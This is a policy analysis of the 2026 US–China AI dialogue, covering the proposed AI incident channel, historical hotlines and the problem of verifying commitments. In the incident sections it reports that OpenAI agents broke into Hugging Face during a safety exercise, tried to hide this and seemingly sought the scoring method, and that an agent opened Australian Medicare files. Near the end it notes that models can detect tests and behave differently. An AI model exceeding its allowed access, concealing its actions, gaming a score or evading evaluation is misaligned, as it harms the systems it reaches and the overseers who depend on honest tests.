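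Chinese scholars who wrote about the talks that week mostly hoped for modest results. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic. She proposed that the two sides exchange methods of evaluating models, rehearse AI emergencies together or in parallel, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. American officials later promoted the exchange of evaluation methods and the incident channel, though there is no evidence that they got these ideas from her.

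Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on model evaluation and incident reports if both sides contributed, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. As aisafetychina notes, none of these scholars was stating official policy.

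### What changed minds in Washington?

In May 2026 the Trump administration agreed to discuss AI safety with China, fifteen months after Vance told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about it.

The most likely reason is that the newest models had become much better at hacking. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change in both capitals to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing, in an essay published the day Trump arrived.

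A model that finds unknown software flaws can help a company fix them or help a criminal exploit them. As long as an American developer keeps such a model to itself, the US government can deal with the developer. It loses that option if thieves copy the model's weights or a foreign company publishes a similarly capable model for anyone to download. China promotes open models, so an American government worried about hackers has a practical reason to talk to Beijing. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors fits this explanation well.

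In July, Asia Times reported a different explanation from Chinese state media and commentators, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai that month. But the presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier, which counts against this explanation. Competition may still have influenced what the Americans wanted to discuss. Asia Times also expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda in Washington, but the two governments did not mention it in what they later announced about AI.

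The change of mind was also limited. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump kept dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity, and that only weeks before the September summit he asked American companies not to slow down. His administration had accepted that powerful models in the wrong hands were dangerous, but not that anybody should build them more slowly.

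### New York, September

The first talks took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, as part of regular trade consultations. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The system would cover incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two sides kept chip controls out of the AI discussion.

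China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". That description covers the economic consultations as a whole, so readers can infer little from it about AI, even though diplomats often use "candid" when the two sides have disagreed.

China had less need than in Geneva to use a meeting on AI risk to complain about American technology restrictions, because He Lifeng's team was meeting Bessent's on trade anyway and could raise its complaints there. This may be the main benefit of having economic officials run the AI talks, though it leaves the complaints unresolved.

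It is unclear whether the New York talks count as the first round of the new dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI, and in July the Washington Examiner had described the planned meeting as the first on the subject under Trump. But the two governments formally announced the dialogue only after the Washington summit, five days later. China's text says that they "agree on the establishment" of it, as if it did not yet exist.

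The New York talks were the first exchange under the agreement reached in May, or the second round of government talks on AI if Geneva is included. The best evidence is that both governments promised a "next exchange" after the summit, which implies that one had already taken place. Xi also told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could "continue" their dialogue on AI, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He may, however, have been thinking of Geneva. The Washington summit gave the arrangement a name and official standing.

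The numbering has some practical importance because the 2024 talks ended after one round. The session due in November was therefore the first real test of whether the new dialogue would last.

### Washington: one agreement, two accounts

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, 25 September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the fact sheet. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on Saturday with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh point. The table compares the two documents on AI.

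| Subject | White House fact sheet | China's eight points |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Title | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
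| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Absent |

These sentences, like other parts of the two documents, are too similar for the two governments to have drafted them separately. In both documents, the governments recall that their countries "fought side by side" in the Second World War and welcome two giant pandas "leased by China" to Atlanta. Officials presumably agreed on a common text, which each government then adjusted for its own readers.

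As a result, the dialogue and the channel are better supported than most of what the two countries have reported about their AI talks. The two governments signed no joint statement, but neither can plausibly claim that the other invented these promises. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the only other bilateral commitment on AI that both governments have reported in matching wording.

The two sides committed only to meet and exchange views. Both texts set a date for one more exchange but do not say how often officials will meet after that, who will attend or which risks they will discuss. They also leave out the aim Bessent gave in May, to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Xi raised a similar aim in his talks with Trump, calling for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, but the eight points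 do not include it.

Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

On AI, the two accounts contradict each other only about the technology's name. According to the fact sheet, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". China's eight points use "AI" throughout.

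Trump's reason for the change is that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the talks he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. That is a weaker claim than the one in his government's fact sheet, since liking the name doesn't mean Xi agreed to use it.

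The Chinese Foreign Ministry avoided saying whether Xi had agreed to the name. An unnamed spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", but added that AI was still developing and that all parties could hold discussions and "seek consensus". This suggests that the two presidents had not already reached a consensus on the name. The statement reads as a polite refusal, and China has continued to use the term "AI".

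Beijing had good reason to be polite about the name "superintelligence". Trump cares about it, and Chinese officials could let him use it in American documents without giving anything up. Adopting it themselves would have been more awkward. Specialists have long used the word for a system far more capable than people, so using it for today's chatbots in a Chinese document would confuse readers. China would also have had to explain why its Global AI Governance Initiative and its new World AI Cooperation Organization still had "AI" in their names.

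The disagreement has done less harm in the bilateral talks than it did in APEC. But if the Americans give SI a narrower legal meaning, the two halves of the dialogue might cover different systems.

### No brakes

Trump told the public before the summit not to expect limits on AI. He expected AI to be a major subject of the talks but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", Mint reported. He added, "That is China's position also." On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

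China has not confirmed that it shares this position. In Washington, Xi instead emphasized a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, which amounted to a mild complaint about US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Still, Trump's claim has some support, since China has not proposed slowing development either.

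In a post on X after the summit, Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, supported diplomacy with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said Washington would reject any "globalist scheme of control".

None of this conflicts with the dialogue or the incident channel, because the two governments can exchange views and warn each other of accidents without limiting how fast their companies develop AI. That is probably why Trump could accept both measures. It also means that the September agreement does little to address the concern that the pace of development is itself dangerous.

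Trump has been less clear about sharing technology. On 20 November he suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" because it helped other countries catch up, according to TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. The same week, he told Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. His remarks suggest that he wants to keep the newest technology at home and might sell older products.

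### Bessent's speech

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose while speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The committee had helped to convene the unofficial talks on AI testing a year earlier. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the work had begun "at President Trump's direction".

He expected American and Chinese officials to share best practices on two subjects: how to test advanced models before developers release them, and how to keep human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. He said the meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

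The idea of comparing tests goes beyond the September texts, which do not mention testing. If the two governments did compare tests, it would be their first joint technical work on AI safety. An exchange of best practices would not require either side to hand over a model or reveal its test results. For example, American and Chinese officials could each explain how they test whether a chatbot gives useful help with a biological weapon. Each side could then more easily judge the other's claims that a model was safe.

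Some testing methods would be hard to share. A detailed test for biological or cyber risks can guide an attacker, and a government that knows exactly how its rival tests models also learns what the rival can't detect. Officials would probably start with general procedures, such as how long to test a model and who should do it.

Bessent said only that he "expected" this exchange, and China has not announced it. Cai's conditions in May suggest that Beijing might share its results, but only if the United States contributed equally.

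He was also cautious about the incident channel, saying the two countries were still setting it up. It was evidently not yet operating seven weeks after the summit. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Xi again called for closer communication on AI risks and for human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also reported that both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI, as The Straits Times noted, but gave no details.

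The White House had not released its own readout when CNA published its analysis of the meeting, so American claims about the AI discussion come from what Bessent and Trump told the press. Bessent reported an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

Trump made a broader claim at a press conference on 20 November. He said that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, or guardrails, according to TVN24. He did not explain what they were, and could have meant the incident channel, the exchange on testing, the military understanding or something new. He also announced that he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, and admitted that he had not yet discussed this with his advisers, so his remark about safety mechanisms may have been spontaneous too.

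Trump's statement is also hard to reconcile with his attack on regulation at the APEC meeting the day before. The two are compatible only if the mechanisms do not restrict developers. A line for warning the other government or a comparison of testing methods would not restrict them, but a shared limit on what a model may do would. Until he or his officials say more, the most cautious interpretation is that he was describing the September agreement in grander language.

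### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November. It is still uncertain whether they held one, partly because it is unclear what would count as an exchange.

The Shenzhen summit may itself have been the exchange. The Korea Times read the September fact sheet this way, and Bessent's remark that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue offers some support. If so, the exchange took place between the presidents on 19 November, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside Trump, and produced a general pledge to cooperate.

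This interpretation is not very convincing. The Straits Times reported that the meeting lasted an hour, and the presidents also had to deal with trade, Iran, Taiwan and drugs, so they could hardly have compared methods of testing models as well. In its account of the meeting, China called for more communication on AI but did not say that the promised exchange had just taken place.

The other possibility is a separate meeting of officials. UDN had reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. There is no known public account of that meeting. The two governments may have held it in private or postponed it.

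American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it six days later. An AI meeting on 27 November, if announced as quickly, would have become public by about 3 December. But this is only one example, and trade officials have more reason to publicise progress on tariffs than security officials have to discuss AI risks. The lack of an announcement is a reason to doubt that the AI meeting took place, but it does not show that it didn't.

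A missed date would not necessarily be serious, since the talks due by mid-July slipped to September and still produced an agreement. But if the two countries missed the second meeting without explanation, the dialogue would start to look like the one that lapsed after Geneva.

### Before Miami

As of 4 December, neither government is known to have promised a new agreement on AI at the Miami summit. According to CNA, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for US–China relations. The plan could include a timetable for the AI dialogue if both sides agree.

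Trade may take up most of Trump and Xi's attention. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China was threatening countermeasures against the latest American chip rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's officials needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the Miami summit.

Trump is also weaker at home, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this left him less room to deliver what he had promised. The loss of Congress should affect the AI talks less than trade, since a president can hold a dialogue or open a telephone line without new legislation. Some Democrats want to go much further than Trump on AI. VOA quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and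 ban superintelligence.

The table lists what officials announced in 2026 and what was known to be in operation by 4 December.

| Announcement | Date | Who announced it | Known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between governments on AI | May | China and Bessent; absent from the White House fact sheet | Officials met in New York in September |
| SI Dialogue, or China–US AI Dialogue | 25–26 September | Both governments | Exists officially; no session since the summit is confirmed |
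| Next exchange, by or in November | 25–26 September | Both governments | Unsettled |
| Incident channel | 25–26 September | Both governments | Still being set up on 10 November; not known to be open |
| The name "super intelligence" | 25 September | The White House | Americans use it; China still says AI |
| Exchange of testing practices | 10 November | Bessent | Not known to have begun |
| More cooperation on AI | 19 November | China | No details published |
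| Humans in military decisions | 20 November | Bessent | No written text |
| Joint safety mechanisms | 20 November | Trump | No details published |

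## How could a channel for AI incidents work?

Each government has published only one sentence about the incident channel. According to Sputnik, Bessent added on 10 November that it would be a direct line for prompt warnings of serious incidents. The public still does not know who will answer the line, which events call for a warning, what a warning should contain or how quickly it must arrive.

### What the two governments have left open

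Bessent's original proposal covered only national security events, a limit that neither government's September text repeats. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented the idea as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Bessent told reporters it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

As of 17 November, public statements still did not say what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. These would need different people to handle them, since a finance ministry could deal with the crash but not the break-in.

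The most detailed Chinese description of the unfinished work is *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. In Yuyuan Tantian's view, they should settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what to do about a government that fails to report. It also argued that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise.

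If officials did meet on 27 November, they may have answered some of these questions in private. UDN reported beforehand that the two teams had held several exchanges, in person and online, about the agenda and who should attend. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, points out that the channel is a separate commitment from the dialogue, so officials could open it even if the dialogue stalled.

### From an accident to an answer

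A working channel needs five steps: a company notices an incident, it tells its own government, officials judge whether the incident is serious enough to report, they notify the other government, and that government replies. The published proposals cover some of these steps much better than others.

AI incidents can be hard to notice. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can take thousands of actions before anyone checks what it has done. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can search its records afterwards. Developers of open models, which include many leading Chinese ones, have no such records when someone else runs the model. In those cases the first warning would have to come from the victim or from the company whose machines the agent was using. EconoTimes described Bessent's promise as covering incidents that involve a country's own models.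 It is unclear whether that includes a Chinese model that a criminal in a third country has downloaded.

The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. This is the most important of the proposals, because a government can't tell the other country about an incident it doesn't know about.

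Existing reporting rules cover only some AI incidents. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. These rules are mainly for victims and do not clearly cover a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system abroad.

California's frontier AI law, as signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the law's definition covers only cases where somebody has already died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has come about. The reports also go to the state's emergency office, which would have to pass them to the federal government before anyone could warn China.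 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that his state could go first. California can improve the reporting, but it can't represent the United States in a channel with the Chinese government.

Officials next need a threshold for using the channel, and the three on record differ widely. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent's "national security event" could be stricter or looser than either, since each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

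A low threshold for notices would produce many about minor trouble, and officials would learn to ignore them. If the threshold were high, the channel would go unused for years and its staff would have no practice when they needed it. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has proposed addressing this with shared terms for AI risks and agreed levels of response. Yuyuan Tantian also put classifying and grading risks first, and asked which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.

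With severity levels, the two governments would not have to choose a single threshold for reporting. They might, for example, list small break-ins in a monthly exchange, report larger ones within a day and telephone at once about anything that endangers life. At the top level, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA, both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

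The notice could be short. The receiving government needs to know what happened and when, which of its systems the agent reached, whether the agent is still active and whom to call. It does not need the model or a full account of how the agent got in. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful during tensions, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice may reveal a weakness that the recipient could exploit elsewhere, or show how capable an unreleased model is. Officials who fear that will wait until they have removed everything sensitive, so it would be better to agree on a minimal first notice and send the details later.

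Triolo also thought the line would need dedicated technical staff, whom the governments could place in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. CAISI, the American testing centre, is an obvious candidate. China's national computer emergency centre looks like a better counterpart than CnAISDA, the country's AI safety association. Neither government has named either body for this role.

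A direct link between companies would be quicker. Stanciuc notes that, before the September talks, Nikkei reported that the Americans intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Companies might share information about criminals who attack them both. An American company would be much more reluctant to tell a Chinese competitor about a break-in, and its lawyers would probably advise it to go to the US government first.

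### Telling an accident from an attack

The last step, the other government's response, has received the least attention, though it determines whether a warning reduces tension. Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a government should help contain an accident but may retaliate if it believes it is under attack.

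An accident and a deliberate attack can look the same to the victim, and a state that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times. But he found it unclear how either government could assure the other that an incident involving its infrastructure was not deliberate.

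Some evidence is harder to fake than a denial. If Washington warns Beijing before Chinese engineers have noticed anything, it gives up the surprise that an attacker would want to keep. If it says it stopped the agents at noon, Chinese engineers can check whether the activity ended then. If it lists every system the agents reached, including some the victim had not found, the victim can check the list against its own records. None of this is proof, since an intelligence service could sacrifice one operation to protect another, but it would give officials in Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating.

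The channel is less suited to deliberate attacks, because no government will report its own. A government might report an attack by criminals, a danger on which the two countries have similar interests.

### Two incidents, moved to China

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 show how the steps would work if we imagine that the victims had been in China. Both accidents involved agents from the American developer OpenAI, and both victims were actually in friendly countries.

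Hugging Face is an American platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into it during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

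If the platform had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have known by 16 July about a large, coordinated intrusion whose perpetrators had tried to hide the evidence. If there had been any sign that it came from American machines, it would have looked like an operation by an American intelligence service. Washington could not have corrected that impression, because OpenAI did not yet know. A channel on which each government only announces its own accidents would have been useless for those four days.

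The channel could still have helped if it also carried questions. On 16 July Chinese officials could have asked whether any American laboratory had been running a large number of agents the previous weekend. Only a few companies could have been responsible, and an official with their telephone numbers might have got an answer in a day. OpenAI would then have known four days sooner what to search for. None of the proposals described above mentions questions from the victim's side, and adding them would be an easy improvement.

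In August, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a conclusion that Washington might eventually have shared with Beijing. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the exercise was scored. A Chinese official who heard this from an American one in July might not have believed it, because it is a strange motive for a cyberattack. Attaching records would have made the explanation more persuasive, but they took weeks to examine.

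In Australia the delay was much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Even a perfect hotline between the two governments would not have shortened the delay, because all of it arose in noticing and reporting the incident, before either government knew.

These two causes need different remedies. A company that notices an incident late needs better monitoring and a duty to search its records after any similar accident, while a deadline would help if the company notices early but doesn't report it. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't speed up discovery. In the Hugging Face case, it would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 4 August, assuming that the law covered the break-in.

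The table applies each step to both incidents. The judgements on thresholds come from applying the proposals by Triolo, Chan and Bessent to what is publicly known.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The victim's side knows | By 16 July | 10 September |
| The developer identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 10 September |
| Triolo: unauthorised access | Yes | Yes |
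| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bessent: national security event | Arguable | Arguable, since the files were a government's |
| Earliest notice to Beijing, had the victim been Chinese | 20 July | 10 September, unless OpenAI knew sooner |
| Where the delay arose | Tracing the agents | Noticing or reporting |

Chan's threshold suits the worst accidents, but it would probably have kept both of these incidents off the line, which would have been a mistake. Neither is known to have hurt anybody, but if the Chinese government found an American company's agent in its citizens' medical files, it would want an explanation within hours. It would also want to know whether the agent had copied anything and who still had the data. The threshold for this channel should therefore depend on how an incident will look to the other government, as well as how much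 damage it does.

### The hotline of 1963

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline because messages had travelled dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. One of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President John F. Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive and be translated. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 and opened the line that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders and their translators are less likely to misunderstand a written text. Operators sent test messages every hour.

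American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Americans explained the movements of their warships near the Soviet fleet, which could otherwise have been mistaken for preparations to join the fighting. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose, letting one government explain an incident that the other might misread as hostile.

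An AI channel could easily copy the hotline's constant testing. The hotline's main technical achievement, its speed, would add little, because email already reaches Beijing in a second and the slow part in 2026 was finding out what had happened. The 1963 hotline memorandum also did not say when either side had to use the line. A 1971 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The September 2026 texts promise a line but include no such duty. The word "unexplained" would be well worth borrowing, because it would require officials to call before they understand the cause.

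### Incidents at sea, 1972

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other, sometimes causing collisions. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks and to use agreed signals. They exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés at each other's embassies. They also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

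Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. The yearly review probably helped most. Naval officers compared logs and photographs of particular cases with little publicity, and they largely kept the meetings going when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s.

AI officials could copy this almost unchanged. A yearly meeting of engineers about real incidents would give the two sides a stock of cases, which Yuyuan Tantian considers essential for learning how the risks develop. The comparison with warships is limited, because naval officers can order a captain to behave differently, while the agents in these incidents belonged to a company. Also, nobody at Hugging Face could see who was behind the break-in, whereas a captain can see the ship that nearly hit his.

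### Nuclear accidents, 1986

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the closest model. When a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own plant, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the convention within five months of the accident.

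The convention covers most of what the AI channel lacks. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed, or may cross, a border and could affect another state's safety. It must notify the countries at risk directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice must include details such as the time, place, likely cause and expected spread, and each country must name a contact point that is always available. Since 1990 governments have also used a common seven-level scale for nuclear events, and Liu wants a similar one for AI.

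China and the United States both joined the convention in the 1980s, so they have already accepted for another technology that a government must warn other countries about an accident, even at a plant it does not run.

Its record is mixed because the state where the accident happened decides whether to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no government ever reported an accident. Europeans knew about the release anyway because instruments in other countries can detect radioactive material. An AI agent may leave traces that only its victim can read, or none at all, so a government would find an AI accident easier to hide.

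### The lines that nobody answered

American and Chinese officials already have telephone lines, but the military ones have a poor record. In August 2022 Beijing suspended the hotline with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a call.

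The equipment worked, but Chinese leaders did not want to talk. Chinese strategists have long suspected that crisis lines make the American armed forces bolder near China's coast, the way a seat belt might encourage someone to drive too fast. Refusing a call is also a low-risk way to show displeasure. The two countries agreed to restore the channel in November 2023, but UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they have made only limited use of it.

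The two sides are now trying again with a new working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. A Chinese senior colonel and a Pentagon official responsible for China led the meeting. The Pentagon reported that both sides recognised the importance of practical ways to communicate, but gave no details of any agreement.

A hotline for cyber disputes was equally short-lived. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime. It was part of a ministerial dialogue that met three times. A successor dialogue met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed.

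The AI channel could also go unanswered, particularly because it grew out of trade talks. If the tariff truce collapses in January 2027, Beijing could stop answering in protest, as it did over Taiwan and the balloon. Officials can reduce this risk by having technical staff run the line and exchange something every week, even if only a test message. The staff would then know each other, and a refusal to answer would be easy to notice. But officials can't remove the risk, since either government could order its staff to stop responding.

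A country hit by an AI incident has more reason to answer the phone than one in a military encounter. When an American aircraft flies near the Chinese coast, Beijing wants the flights to stop and may see silence as a way to press for that. When an AI agent is out of control in a hospital network, the victim needs the other country's help to stop it and would hurt itself by refusing the call. Chinese officials would have had little reason to leave the phone unanswered in July if they thought the caller could tell them who was in their systems.

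Analysts who spoke to VOA had modest hopes for the first exchange, such as a conversation about recent incidents, safety practices and how each side sees the risks. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would be good ones to discuss. Their main dates are already public, so American officials would give away few secrets, and Chinese officials could say at what point they would have wanted a call.

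## What stands in the way of firmer commitments?

The United States and China have so far promised to talk, to warn each other of AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A firmer commitment would limit what their companies build, for example by capping the size of training runs or holding back any model that failed an agreed test. Each government would then have to give something up without knowing whether its main rival was doing the same.

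### Why both sides may race

When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails in May, he said it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", according to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Both governments may fear a disaster, but each also fears that the other will get the most powerful AI first. If China slowed down, the United States could extend its lead by carrying on. If China raced while the United States slowed down, the United States would lose its lead and still face the danger from Chinese models. Racing looks better to Washington in either case, and Beijing can reason in the same way. Both may therefore race even if each would prefer that both slowed down, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

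A promise to slow down helps only if each side expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Suppose two governments agree to cap the size of training runs. A government that secretly breaks the cap gains G, which it keeps even if the other side finds out. If it is caught, it loses L, perhaps because the other government imposes sanctions. If the chance of detection is p, its expected loss is p × L, so it does better by keeping the promise only when p is greater than G/L.

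If G is 10 and L is 25, the chance of detection must be above 40 per cent. If G doubles to 20, it must be above 80 per cent. Once G passes 25, even certain detection would not be enough.

The gain from cheating, G, is likely to grow as models improve, because a government that expects AI to decide wars or transform its economy has more to gain from a secret lead. A cap that held in one year could fail two years later with the same inspectors. Negotiators could respond by raising the penalty, L. With G at 20, an L of 50 would bring the chance of detection needed to deter cheating back down to 40 per cent. But the penalty must be believable, and a government that depends on its rival for chips or minerals may hesitate to impose one.

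The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model, however. If an AI system that nobody can control would harm the country that built it as much as any other, a lead gained in secret is worth little. Each government would then want to slow down as long as the other did, and would mainly need reassurance that the other was doing so. But this holds only if both leaders believe in the danger, and Trump's refusal to slow American companies suggests that he gives more weight to the lead than to the danger.

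The incentive to cheat also depends on what a commitment covers. Singer argues that neither government can contain the worst kinds of misuse alone. Neither gains much by breaking a promise to keep terrorists from getting a model that can help them make a biological weapon. The gain from breaking a cap on training is much larger.

### What inspectors could check

In *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, doubts that promises nobody can enforce or verify would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior", and says American officials should therefore be sceptical of such guardrails.

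Large data centres are the easiest thing to check because satellites can photograph their power lines, substations and cooling equipment. Since 2025 the research group Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of the largest sites, mostly in the United States. But a photograph cannot show what the computers are doing, so an analyst could not tell a forbidden training run from a chatbot serving millions of customers.

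Chip stocks are harder to verify, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could compare serial numbers in a data centre with factory and export records. The US government already has some of these records. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If inspectors could not find 1% of those chips, about 9,000 would be missing. The records also leave out smuggled chips and those that China makes itself.

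The most valuable thing to know is how people are using the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified six largely independent ways to check this, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. The researchers thought states could eventually use these methods to verify an agreement on large-scale AI, but that the technical ones still needed a great deal of development.

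Verification devices built into chips would need China's consent. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Either government can suspect that a device that reassures the other is a spying tool.

Two governments could agree on how to test models before release, and a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model it tested so that others could confirm it released the same one. But Singer describes current tests as nascent and largely unstandardised, and points out that models change after release. The 2026 edition of the international scientific report that Bengio leads also warned that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

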